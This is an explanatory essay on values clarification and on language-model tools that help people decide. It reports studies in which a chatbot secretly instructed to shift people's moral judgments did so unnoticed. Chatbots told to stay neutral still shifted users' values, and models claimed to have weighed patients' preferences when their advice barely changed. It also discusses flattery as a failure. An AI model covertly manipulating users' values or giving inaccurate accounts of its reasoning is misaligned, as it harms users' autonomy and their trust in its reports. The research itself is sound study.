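The classic evidence comes from gambling experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. People considered two bets, one with a good chance of a small win and one with a small chance of a larger win. Many chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second when asked what each was worth. Someone with a settled preference should favour the same bet both times. The usual explanation is that naming a price makes people think about the size of the prize, while choosing makes them think about their chance of winning it.

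Patients' priorities can change quickly too. A review that Witteman and colleagues later updated describes men with early prostate cancer who used a decision aid. Within several hours, almost all of them changed their account of which attributes affected their decision, although they had already talked to two specialists. Their first answers may still have reflected real priorities, since a man who learns that a treatment can cause incontinence has good reason to add it to his list. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether patients learned something relevant or formed new values during the exercise.

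The results of *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, are harder to explain as learning. The patients rated the importance of various aims for end-of-life care, and the median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for suffering as little as possible. These aims can conflict, so patients who had thought about the conflict should have tended to rate one higher and the other lower, but the ratings showed no such pattern. They also had little connection with the treatments patients preferred. Many of the patients had apparently never decided how much time they would give up for comfort, so an exercise could not have revealed their decision.

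Values clarification probably both reveals and shapes what people care about. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* reserves the word "values" for broad and fairly stable attitudes, such as a dislike of risk, and uses "preferences" for rankings of particular features, which people construct as they learn about the options. The daughter considering a care home may have always known that she owes her father a great deal, but she may not know before she visits any homes whether a lively dining room matters more than being ten minutes' drive away.

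Interviews with frail older people fit this view. According to *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, long-term goals and family support tended to keep their care preferences stable, while a new understanding of their health tended to change them. When people had several preferences, only the one they ranked first became less stable. Asking people what matters most to them may therefore produce less stable answers than asking what matters to them.

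### Different exercises, different priorities

If exercises only uncovered existing values, similar groups should end up with similar priorities whichever exercise they did. Three trials, run by overlapping teams, tested this with screening decisions.

In *Comparing 3 techniques for eliciting patient values for decision making*, Pignone, Howard and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 911 American and Australian men aged 50 to 70 to one of three exercises about the PSA test, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer. One group read a balance sheet of the test's main attributes, which a companion paper, *A comparison of US and Australian men’s values and preferences*, classes as an implicit method. Another group rated and ranked the attributes, and the third did a discrete choice experiment. All the men then named the most important attribute, chose between unlabelled descriptions of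 screening and no screening, and said whether they intended to have the test.

| Men who… | Balance sheet | Rating and ranking | Discrete choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| put a lower chance of dying from prostate cancer first | 35.1% | 54.4% | 32.5% |
| preferred the unlabelled option that resembled PSA screening | 43.7% | 34.2% | 20.2% |
| intended to have a PSA test | 77.1% | 76.8% | 73.5% |

The men were randomly assigned to exercises, so the exercises almost certainly caused the differences in the first two rows. One plausible reason is that a man who ranks "chance of dying" against "side effects" thinks about death in general and puts it first. In a choice experiment he sees specific amounts, and a small reduction in his risk may not seem worth much trouble. If so, men who did different exercises were answering different questions. But all the men answered the same question afterwards, so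 the exercise must at least have changed how they understood that question.

The first two rows are also hard to reconcile. The men who ranked attributes were the most likely to put avoiding death first, yet they were less keen on the screening option than the men who read the balance sheet. A researcher who used each man's top priority to judge whether his choice matched his values could easily have been wrong about many of them.

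Intentions hardly differed between the groups, but this may not mean that the men had a firm view of the PSA test that the exercises left unchanged. In the discrete choice group, 73.5% intended to have the test but only 20.2% preferred the option that resembled it, so at least 53% intended to have a test they had not chosen when it was unnamed. More than 40% of the men in the trial had had a PSA test within the past year, so habit or a doctor's advice may have determined their intentions. If so, the exercises changed what the men said about their values but not their plans.

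Brenner, Howard and colleagues (2014) ran a similar comparison with 920 adults in *Comparing 3 values clarification methods for colorectal cancer screening decision-making*. Reducing the risk of cancer was the most important attribute for 69.8% of those who rated and ranked, 54.7% of those who read a balance sheet and 49.3% of those who did a choice experiment. The exercise affected how many people put it first, but it was the leading attribute in all three groups. The groups did not differ meaningfully in their intentions to have screening or their choices between unlabelled tests.

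A smaller trial of 104 people had found much the same. In *Conjoint analysis versus rating and ranking for values elicitation and clarification*, Pignone, Brenner and colleagues (2012) reported that 76% of people who ranked attributes put risk reduction first, compared with 56% of those who made 16 choices between hypothetical tests. This result is less convincing because the researchers took the first group's top attribute from the ranking but calculated the second group's with a statistical model. The two larger trials avoided this problem by asking everyone directly.

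All three trials concerned familiar decisions. In both bowel screening trials, many participants were already up to date with their tests. The daughter has no established habit to guide her choice of care home, so an exercise might influence her decision more than it influenced theirs.

### Deliberation and intuition

Most explicit exercises require people to think about each part of a decision separately. Some experiments suggest that this can make choices worse. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them gave ratings that agreed less with those of experts. In 1993 Wilson and other colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, and those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their poster a few weeks later.

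Wilson's explanation is that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preference to fit. It is easier to explain why a cat poster is funny than why a painting would be pleasant to live with.

In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that people choosing between cars with many features chose better after a distracting puzzle than after careful thought, which the researchers attributed to unconscious thinking. But in 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people and found no benefit from distraction. They also found that the earlier positive results came mainly from small studies.

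That failure does not refute the jam and poster experiments, which tested the effect of giving reasons, not of distraction. But those experiments were small too, and they concerned matters of taste. The plasterer's choice also depends on facts he can't learn from a gut feeling, such as that an operation will keep him off work for three months.

The trials of values exercises offer only limited reassurance that the exercises don't shape people's values. They found slightly more choices that matched people's stated values, but if giving reasons distorts what people say they value, this measure won't detect the distortion. A student who writes that he likes humour and then takes the cat poster would count as having made a matching choice, even if writing down reasons had distorted what he said he liked.

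In 2013 Marieke de Vries and colleagues argued that many decision aids push patients towards deliberation without good evidence that it helps, and that designers should look for ways to use intuition as well. In the same year Arwen Pieterse and colleagues, whose recommendations Witteman and colleagues cite, drew on several theories of how people decide to propose that exercises should help people form a good mental picture of the options, delay settling on a favourite, recall relevant values and take their time. The plasterer could follow this advice by noting his first reaction, studying the figures, and returning to the decision a few days later. If his reaction still conflicted with the figures, he could check whether the list of attributes was missing something.

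In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that supports both modes. They recruited 128 people in the middle of a major life decision and had them write down their thoughts without help. The chatbot then sorted these thoughts into categories such as feelings and personal values, outside circumstances, and past experience. At each turn it either raised a neglected category or asked for more detail about a thought the person had barely developed. A comparison chatbot had the same language model and broad goals but kept no profile of the person's thoughts.

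People who used the comparison chatbot wrote in a similar, mostly analytical way. Users of the adaptive one wrote more varied reflections and felt better supported in considering all sides of the decision. The study measured the reflections by counting types of words, and nobody made a decision during the experiment, so it did not test whether combining the modes improves choices. It does suggest that a chatbot without special design will tend to favour deliberation.

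### When construction is acceptable

Forming a preference during the exercise is not necessarily a problem, because a patient without a settled preference has to form one somehow. Accurate information and a fair exercise are a better basis for it than a neighbour's story or a surgeon's tone of voice. If the patient considers the preference and endorses it, it is hers, however recently she formed it. People have always worked out what they want by talking to friends, and few would call a friend's good question manipulation.

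Some developers intend their aids to help patients construct preferences. *Development of a patient decision aid* describes an aid for people with a superficial skin cancer and a limited life expectancy. Patients found it confusing to rank statements such as "I want to avoid surgery", so the developers replaced the task with stories about hypothetical patients who had different reasons for their choices. The stories were meant to help readers construct a preference by identifying with one of these patients.

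The reply is persuasive, but it depends on the process being balanced and the person endorsing the result, and both are hard to check. The three PSA exercises produced different priorities, and nothing about them marks one as fair and the others as slanted, so requiring balance does not settle which one to use. Endorsement is also weak evidence if the same process produced it.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows that people may barely notice when a conversation is changing their moral judgments. In the study, 53 young adults rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager's promotion of an underperforming relative. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale,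 and two weeks later it was 6.8. Participants found this chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a control chatbot that discussed non-moral matters.

The persuasive chatbot argued for lowering high ratings and raising low ones. Extreme ratings also tend to move toward the middle when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out as the explanation.

A chatbot can also influence a decision without arguing for a verdict. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change US defence spending. Chatbots that framed the question in terms of particular values changed people's choices, compared with a neutral chatbot. Some people whose values clashed with the frame became more attached to their original preference.

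A patient's endorsement of her answer would mean more if she still gave it after learning how the exercise worked and what answer a different exercise would have produced. If she ranks attributes and then chooses between treatments a week later, getting the same answer both times gives her good reason to trust it. Different answers show that her priorities are still unsettled, which is useful to know before an operation.

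### A chatbot with instructions not to steer

The chatbots that changed people's minds in those two studies were deliberately slanted. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with chatbots instructed to stay neutral.

Two hundred American adults each advised three strangers on real dilemmas that the researchers had taken from Reddit. One stranger had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner preferred to stay. Another was an 18-year-old who wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third had signed a lease two hours away from his family, who relied on him for rent and the care of a disabled sibling. In each dilemma, the person's own interests conflicted with obligations to others, and advice in either direction was defensible. The order of the dilemmas varied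 between participants.

After writing advice on each dilemma, participants filled in a third of a standard questionnaire about their own values, rating 19 short descriptions of people from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rahman and colleagues used four groups of values:

- **openness to change**, such as independence and new experiences;
- **self-enhancement**, such as achievement and power;
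- **conservation**, such as security and tradition;
- **self-transcendence**, which is concern for other people and the wider world.

They subtracted each person's average rating across all 19 descriptions, so that someone who rated everything highly would not appear to care more about everything. They then calculated a score for personal focus:

(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

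The multipliers are the numbers of descriptions in each group. A score of zero means personal and social values have equal priority, and a positive score means personal values come first.

Nobody had help with the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The instructions named no values and described the chatbot as a thinking partner, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". Every conversation began with the same request for the main things to weigh, and participants could start writing their advice after five messages or ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed text of about 350 words that the researchers made from the three models' output.

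People in all four groups started out slightly more socially than personally focused. After the conversations, personal focus rose 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than with the fixed text, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini. Dividing these differences by the spread of people's starting scores gives moderate effect sizes (*d*) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. Earlier experiments that tried to change people's values had effects of about this size.

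Most of the change came from self-enhancement, with participants giving achievement and status more importance after using the chatbots. Their raw ratings of concern for others barely fell.

By the third dilemma, the differences between the chatbot users and the fixed-text group were close to zero. About a third of the narrowing occurred because personal focus kept rising slowly in the fixed-text group, and the rest because it fell among the chatbot users. A temporary shift can still matter, because someone might resign or sign a lease during it.

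Participants liked all three chatbots, and their ratings did not predict whose priorities would change. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations in their advice, but the advice did not become more alike across the group. Rahman and colleagues did not score which side the advice favoured, so it is unclear whether the people with a stronger personal focus also told more strangers to take the job.

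The control group makes the result more informative than a before-and-after comparison. People in it faced the same dilemmas and questionnaires, and read AI-written text under the same "thinking partner" label, so none of these can explain the difference. But the conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading and required people to write. The chatbots could also raise new considerations, while the fixed text only restated those already in the dilemma. Any of these differences could have caused the shift, and so could the back-and-forth itself. Earlier research has found that just reflecting on one's values can change them. The experiment had no group who talked to a person or spent the same time writing alone, so it can't show that the cause was specific to AI.

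Participants were also advising other people, not making their own decisions. Giving advice tends to make people think more about ideals than practicalities, and advisers don't bear the consequences. Someone deciding about her own relationship might resist the chatbot's emphasis because she has thought about the decision for months. She might equally talk to the chatbot for longer, reveal more and be influenced more by it.

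### Which values the models favour

Rahman and colleagues suggest that all three chatbots moved people in the same direction because the models lean towards the individualistic values of rich Western countries. Their experiment did not test this, but *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, February 2026) gives it some support. The study used 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. GPT-4o identified the main value behind each of the two options, and the researchers grouped these values into four categories: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. Three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then chose an option in every dilemma.

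For each pair of values, the researchers calculated how often a model picked the option that reflected the first value, then averaged the three results for each value. Benevolence and connection scored lowest with all three models. Exploration and growth scored significantly higher than both connection and security, and about the same as achievement. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so a preference for whichever option came first does not explain the pattern.

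Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an option can serve several values at once, and that a forced choice is unlike an ordinary conversation. They also had no standard for how often the models should favour each value. People may be more likely to ask strangers about a friendship once it has gone bad, when a sensible adviser would often favour leaving. A low score for connection could therefore reflect the dilemmas as well as the models.

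The two studies also match only roughly. Growth is closest to openness to change in Rahman and colleagues' questionnaire, but most of the shift in their experiment came from self-enhancement, which is closer to achievement. Rahman and colleagues also used newer models. A leaning shared by the models is a reasonable explanation for the shift, but to test it researchers would need to measure what the chatbots emphasised and whether that predicted how people's priorities changed.

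### What "neutral" help can mean

The chatbots in the September experiment were instructed not to give a verdict, but people's priorities still shifted. A chatbot can therefore influence what people prioritize even when it withholds a recommendation.

At the other extreme, requiring neutral help to leave a person's priorities exactly as they were would rule out all useful help. A patient who learns about three months of rehabilitation ought to give recovery more thought, and someone with no settled preference has nothing to preserve. In the PSA trial, we can't treat any one of the three groups' priorities as the real ones.

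A more workable standard is that the help should not systematically favour one option or one kind of value, and users should be able to notice its influence and correct for it. A chatbot could ask what matters to the user before it lists any considerations, give the partner as much attention as the promotion, and suggest that the user revisit their answer the next day. The first answer would come too early to be used to weight the considerations, but the user could compare the later answer with it.

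Individual users cannot detect a systematic lean, because each sees only one conversation. Developers can look for one by measuring the priorities of many users before and after they talk to the chatbot. But a shared shift in priorities would not prove bias. If most of the people who ask about caring for a relative have been neglecting their own health, a good adviser would move most of them towards looking after themselves. To tell that adviser from a biased one, somebody also has to judge what those people had been overlooking.

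## Language models that help people work out what matters to them

The chatbots in the September experiment were general-purpose products with a few lines of instructions. Several research groups have built systems specifically to help people think through a decision.

### What conversation adds and what it costs

Suppose the daughter who is considering a care home fills in a worksheet with sliders for cost, distance and quality of nursing. She is most troubled by her promise to her late mother that she would never put her father in a home, but the worksheet has no slider for that. She can write it in the margin, but it won't affect the result. A chatbot can treat the promise like any other attribute. It can ask exactly what she promised, and whether her mother would have held her to it now that her father needs lifting at night. It can also rephrase any question she doesn't understand.

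A conversation can also reveal contradictions. In *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) watched 14 people use a website for planning end-of-life care. One participant had typed that quality of life mattered more than length, and pointed out that the site would still accept a request for aggressive resuscitation without flagging the conflict.

In exchange, designers give up a fixed text. Raters can check a leaflet's balance, developers can cite a source for each figure, and the results of a trial apply to the next patient who reads it. A chatbot writes new text in each conversation, so even a reviewer who has read a hundred conversations can't check in advance what the next patient will read.

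A chatbot's answers can also change when a user questions them, unlike an infection rate printed in a decision aid. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test of ten language models on written medical cases. Asking the models "Are you sure?" gave them no new information but lowered their overall accuracy, and they abandoned more correct diagnoses than wrong ones.

Designers can combine the two. They can keep the medical facts in a checked database, or script the main questions, and leave only the follow-ups to the model.

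### PreCare and end-of-life treatment

Advance care planning means deciding which life-sustaining treatments you would want if illness or injury left you unable to say. Hsu and colleagues first sat in on five group consultations at a hospital in Taiwan, where a doctor, a nurse and a social worker discuss these decisions with patients and their families. A social worker told them about a patient who had said nothing during a consultation and then chosen every treatment. The relatives were shocked, kept asking questions afterwards, and learned that the patient wanted to die with dignity. The patient then changed the decision.

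PreCare is a planning website with three assistants modelled on these consultations. The first interviews the user about subjects such as past bereavements and fears about illness. It asks one question at a time, and a scoring step rates each answer so that vague ones lead to a follow-up. The second answers medical questions. Four doctors checked its answers to 33 common questions, and it uses a database of checked hospital material for anything else. Before the user decides, the third goes through the consequences of each option, including side effects, expense and the work that would fall to carers. The model therefore improvises more when asking about values than when giving medical information.

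Twelve people aged 26 to 73 tried the site with and without the assistants. They wrote an average of about 358 words with the assistants and 88 without. Eleven preferred the version with assistants, and the group also favoured it for exploring values, completeness of knowledge and confidence in the decision.

These results are opinions from a very small group who knew which version had the assistants, and nobody tested what they had learned. Longer answers also don't necessarily mean more thought. One participant said the chat made them want to reply quickly and left less time to think. In a separate usability test, a user skipped no questions because they felt an obligation to reply that few people feel toward a worksheet: "I feel bad not responding when the website has already answered me."

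One participant became less confident when using the assistants, because the conversation showed how poorly they understood the options. This counts against PreCare if confidence is the measure, but it is useful to discover such gaps before signing the form. Another participant would probably have accepted every treatment, but refused them all after learning from the site's questions and answers that resuscitation fails more often than it succeeds. That change came from factual information, not from the interview about values. Refusing everything also looks too sweeping, because the failure rate for resuscitation does not apply to other treatments on the form, such as antibiotics for severe infections.

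### A tool that drafts treatment plans

*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a tool that comes closer to making a recommendation. Juvenile idiopathic arthritis is a chronic joint disease that begins before age 16. The evidence behind its treatment guidelines is limited, and doctors often choose the drugs by themselves. The tool asks patients about their preferences, combines the answers with their medical records, and has OpenAI's o3 model draft up to two drug plans for the patient to discuss with the doctor. The researchers restricted the model to a stored collection of guidelines, drug information and studies.

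Three specialists from Canada and the Netherlands judged the tool's output for ten past cases. They rated it acceptable 97% of the time for safety and for acknowledging the patient's preferences, 70% for appropriateness of treatment and 60% for factual consistency. Some low ratings came from a misreading of the patient's history. In three cases the tool recommended methotrexate, a common arthritis drug, to patients who had taken it before. The specialists objected that these patients' earlier success had come from a combination of drugs, and that methotrexate alone was too weak.

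The tool chose the same types of drug as any given specialist in only one of ten cases, but the specialists also matched each other in at most one case. Barbaric and colleagues think the low agreement reflects both reasonable differences of opinion and weaknesses in the tool.

The 97% for acknowledging preferences is less impressive than it sounds, because the preferences came from another language model, GPT-5, rather than from patients, although the study coordinator did review them. A plan can also acknowledge a preference without following it, for instance by noting that a teenager hates needles and then recommending injections.

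Thirty-four patients, most of them aged 12 to 18, saw a short demonstration of the tool. About half thought it would help them talk to their doctor, and about half answered "maybe" when asked if it would help them choose a medicine. Reflection came mainly from the preferences questionnaire. One patient said it raised good questions they had not been thinking about.

Barbaric and colleagues see the tool as a way to prepare for an appointment, and they rightly caution that their findings are not evidence that it is ready to recommend treatment on its own. The questionnaire is the part most like an ordinary worksheet, and a clinic could use it without the drafted plans.

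### Finding what a person has left out

Reflecti-Mate, the chatbot for big life decisions, looks for gaps in what the user has written. It scores three categories (feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience) by adding the number of separate thoughts in each to the number of elaborations on them.

Suppose the daughter writes about fees, distance, the waiting list and her brother's objections, and elaborates on three of these. Outside circumstances then score 7, with four points for the topics and three for the elaborations. Feelings and values score 1 for a single unexplained mention of guilt, and past experience scores 0. The chatbot can ask a scripted question about past experience, such as what first-hand experience she has of similar situations, or have the language model write a follow-up question about her undeveloped thought about guilt. If she has already given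 brief answers to questions about guilt, the chatbot is less likely to ask about it again.

Of the people who used this version, 72% agreed that its questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of those who used the version without a profile. The two groups gave similar ratings for help with elaborating their thoughts. The scripted questions could explain some of the more varied language that Tarvirdians and colleagues found with the adaptive version. People asked about their emotions will use emotional words, and people asked about past experience will use past-tense verbs, which the researchers counted as a sign of intuition. Ten participants across the two groups either were frustrated that the chatbot only asked questions or had expected it to give advice as well.

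The scoring assumes that uneven coverage is a problem. Some evidence suggests that people miss their own gaps. In *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 40 people wrote without help about decisions such as whether to have children, and they thought their reflections were broader and deeper than the researchers' coding showed. But someone may concentrate on one aspect because it is the most important.

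In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) investigated this by making the chatbot pause whenever it would normally have changed the subject. The chatbot then described the imbalance it had found, asked the user why it might be there, and let the user decide what to explore next. Sixty-two people facing big life decisions went through 232 of these pauses.

The most common explanation, given 28% of the time, was that users had deliberately put one aspect first. In another 20% of cases they identified a tendency in themselves, such as rationalising bad feelings to avoid confronting them, and in 14% they named an emotion or need. The chatbot could not have worked out these reasons from its scores. In one group of 19 pauses with similar scores, users' explanations fell into eight of the nine categories the researchers identified. The daughter may say little about guilt because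 she came to terms with it long ago or because she can't bear to think about it, and her score would be the same.

Users picked the chatbot's intended direction 45% of the time. When they continued, about three-quarters of their choices moved away from the category they had covered most. The researchers take this as a sign that users were willing to broaden their thinking, but it is weak evidence. With three categories, users choosing at random would move away from the most-covered one two-thirds of the time. The study also had no comparison group, and users' explanations may have been rationalisations.

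Even so, it makes a good case for asking users about a gap before steering them towards it, since asking takes only a moment and the chatbot would otherwise be guessing. Equal coverage is also a limited goal, because the daughter could score equally in all three categories without ever considering what her father wants.

### Talking to a future self

Version 5.0 of the international standards allows a decision aid to describe what it is like to live with the consequences instead of asking about values. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, tried something similar for life choices. They asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to name two options they were torn between, such as graduate school and a job. The researchers created animated portraits of the participants 30 years older, which spoke in a copy of their voice. A language model generated the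 portraits' memories of life after choosing one of the options.

Some participants talked to one future self, and others talked to two, one for each option. Another group talked to those two and a third future self, who had taken an option that the model devised from the participant's goals. For example, someone torn between medicine and engineering might meet herself as a professor of bioengineering. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

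Among people who met only the future self from option A, 18% switched to that option, compared with 8% of the control group. For option B the figures were 15% and 5%. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call these effects significant in their abstract, but the *p*-values they report, 0.068 and 0.054, are above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The numbers are also small, as only seven people switched to option A, compared with three in the control group.

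The evidence is better for meeting both future selves. Of the participants who did, 34% switched, compared with 11% of controls. When the model added a third option, 20% chose it, while 3% of the control group switched to an alternative of their own. Nobody had suggested a third option to the control group, so a line of text proposing bioengineering might have worked as well as a talking portrait.

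It is unclear whether the switching was an improvement, because the researchers did not check whether the new choices suited people's values better. Changes in scores on the Decisional Conflict Scale did not differ significantly between the groups. Conflict fell in the group that met the future self from option B, but a fall within one group is poor evidence without a significant difference between groups.

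The future selves also differ from a decision aid's description of consequences. Developers of a leaflet about knee treatment can ask people who have had the operation what the first weeks were like, whereas a future self describes a life that nobody has lived. The researchers also designed every future to show how the choice could turn out well. This treats the options equally but could mislead users about all of them, just as a surgeon would mislead a patient by describing only successful operations and successful courses of physiotherapy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend telling users that the future self is a simulation. It would help more if users could also meet a future self for whom the same choice had gone badly.

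### What the studies measured

Only the study of future selves used a standard measure of decisional conflict, and none of the five measured values congruence.

| Study | Compared with | What the researchers measured | Decisional conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-life planning, Hsu and colleagues | Same website without assistants | Length of answers; users' opinions of their reflection, knowledge and confidence | Not measured |
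| Juvenile arthritis, Barbaric and colleagues | No other tool | Specialists' ratings; patients' opinions after a demonstration | Not measured |
| Reflecti-Mate, Tarvirdians and colleagues | Chatbot without a profile of the user | Types of words used; how supported people felt | Not measured |
| Pauses to discuss gaps, Tarvirdians and colleagues | Nothing | Users' explanations; what they explored next | Not measured |
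| Future selves, Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Thinking as usual | Changes of choice; confidence; sense of agency | No difference between groups |

Di Palma and colleagues recommend that trials compare an AI-assisted process both with usual care and with a good decision aid that does not use AI. If the only comparison is with usual care, a chatbot could get credit for benefits that come from well-organised information.

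### Inferring values from conversation

These systems all start from something the user says about the decision, although the arthritis tool then drafts a plan from it. A model can also infer people's values from conversations about other things. This differs from values clarification because the model can produce an answer even if the person hasn't thought about the question.

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied how people react to a language model's account of their values. Twenty people in their twenties chatted about everyday life for about a month with an AI companion whose instructions did not mention values. A language model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a 57-item values questionnaire, which the participants also filled in themselves.

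By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. But when they compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire answers. They may have preferred it partly because they recognised those answers, but the result still suggests that people can be impressed by a model's account of them and yet find their own more accurate.

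Another test showed that the model had learned something about participants from their chats. Participants rated, from 0% to 100%, how much answers to questions about wealth, community and personal matters sounded like them. Answers based on their chats averaged 77%, and answers written without any personal information averaged 51%.

The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. This broadly matches the preference for growth that other researchers found when models chose between options in Reddit dilemmas. The chats were also an incomplete record. One participant remarked that if she kept talking about her job, any impression of her would be based on her job. Settled commitments may be especially easy to miss. For example, someone who has gone to church every Sunday for 20 years may never mention it because there is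 nothing to discuss.

Yun and colleagues also warn that a persuasive explanation can make people accept a model's account of them whether or not it is accurate. A user who reads that her messages show a strong need for independence may start to interpret her marriage in terms of that need.

### Predicting what a patient would want

The case for inferring a patient's values is strongest when the patient can no longer express them. According to research cited by Hsu and colleagues, about 42% of people need a decision about life-sustaining treatment in their final days, and 70% of those people are unable to make it. Relatives usually decide for them, but often choose differently from how the patient would. Even among spouses, studies have found disagreement in up to 47% of cases.

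In 2024 the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor" for patients who have lost the ability to decide. It would be a language model trained on a person's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, and on other records such as past treatment decisions. The model would estimate which treatment the person would have chosen. An earlier proposal relied on what people with similar characteristics tend to want, so it would have worked less well for anyone with unusual views.

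The argument for such a predictor is that someone has to decide for the patient, and without it a frightened relative often has to guess and may confuse the patient's wishes with their own. A prediction drawn from the patient's own words could correct that guess, or reassure the relative that they aren't just following their own wishes.

But the patient can't confirm or correct the prediction, and a joke to friends at 40 about never wanting to be "kept alive by machines" is not a considered decision about a ventilator at 75. Di Palma and colleagues report that an Italian ethics committee warned that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as an expressed wish, and may conflict with what the family remembers. They also describe a review of 67 studies on using AI to measure or predict patients' values, which found that most applications were still theoretical or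 in early testing. It seems reasonable to treat a well-tested prediction as one piece of evidence that counts for less than anything the patient deliberately said or wrote about the treatment.

The case for predicting a patient's preferences is much weaker when the patient can speak, because a doctor can ask them. The patient's old messages may not reflect what they think now that they have been diagnosed. If they have not yet formed a preference, a prediction replaces the thinking they would have done to form one. Even a correct prediction that a patient will agree to an operation does not give the surgeon permission to perform it.

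The three exercises about prostate screening left similar groups of men with different priorities, so a supporter of prediction could argue that people's own answers are unreliable too. A model that has read years of someone's messages might give a more consistent answer, but that answer can still be wrong, and a person who is present can say so.

Inference can still support values clarification if it only prompts a question, as Di Palma and colleagues recommend. The chatbot could point out that the daughter has mentioned her mother every time they have discussed the care home, and ask whether something about her mother is making the decision harder. She might then talk about the promise, or explain that her mother chose the same home for her own parents.

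Clarifying values early can also reduce the need to predict them later. Some PreCare users liked the summary of their conversation because it could show doctors and relatives why they made their choices. For a family deciding on a patient's behalf, such a summary would be better evidence than a model's inferences from the patient's old emails.

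## Whether a chatbot's advice follows the user's values or flatters the user

Suppose a father tells a chatbot that time with his children matters most to him. He then says he wants to accept a promotion that will take him away three nights a week, and asks for advice. The chatbot could ignore what he said about his children and compare the two jobs on salary and prospects. It could flatter him by saying that he has earned the promotion. Or it could replace his values with its own by telling him that ambition is healthy or that a good father would stay at home.

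Distinguishing these failures is useful because a remedy for one can make another worse. For instance, a model that has learned to disagree more often may start lecturing people.

### Acknowledging values without using them

A chatbot can repeat someone's values back to them and then give the advice it would have given anyway. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested four models for this by giving them the same medical cases with and without a statement of what the patient wanted.

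The two cases came from notes on patients with Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case ended with either a note that the patient had stated no preferences or one of 12 statements of preference, two on each of six subjects. On risk, for example, the patient either accepted higher risks for a chance of a better outcome or wanted the safest option. The other subjects were quality versus length of life, cost, natural remedies, the burden of treatment, and how much say the patient wanted. Four models were each tested on both cases under all 13 conditions, for a total of 104 trials.

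In each trial the model recommended a treatment, scored how aggressive that treatment was from 1 to 5, and marked true or false for whether it had acknowledged the patient's values. It marked true in every readable answer where the patient had stated a preference.

To see whether the advice had changed as well, Basu calculated a value sensitivity index:

Index = (change in the aggressiveness score when the patient states a preference) ÷ 4

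The divisor is 4 because that is the largest possible change on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's recommendations scored 2 when the patient had stated no preference and averaged 4 when the patient accepted higher risks. The change is 2 points, so the index is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. When the patient wanted the safest option, the score changed by half a point on average, so the index is 0.125.

| Model | Score with no stated preference | Average index | Moved in the expected direction |
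|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 75% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 100% |

The last column covers the eight statements for which Basu had predicted a direction, such as more aggressive treatment for someone who accepts risk.

Basu also describes the average shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which does not match the index. The shifts were 0.5 to 1.1 points, and dividing these by 4 gives 13% to 27%. Dividing by 4 again gives 3% to 7%, so Basu probably divided twice by mistake.

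Even the correct figures understate how responsive the models were. Four of the 12 statements were about things like how many options the patient wanted to hear about, which should not affect how aggressive the treatment is. Without those four, the averages rise to between about 0.17 and 0.30. Claude and Gemini also started from a score of 2, so they could move down by only one point for a cautious patient. Together they failed to move in the expected direction five times, and each time the score stayed the same. In four of those cases, the patient wanted less aggressive treatment, which the model may already have been recommending.

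There is also no standard for how far the advice should have moved. If chest discomfort calls for an urgent test, a patient who prefers natural remedies still needs the test. The models assigned the aggressiveness scores themselves, and no clinician checked them. So the experiment doesn't establish that the models' advice moved too little.

The study does show that a model's acknowledgement of a user's preferences is poor evidence that they affected its recommendation. The models had instructions to take stated preferences into account and a box to tick to confirm that they had. They ticked it whether the recommendation changed by two points or not at all. If the chatbot tells the father that it has kept his children in mind, he still has to check whether its advice would have been different if he hadn't mentioned them.

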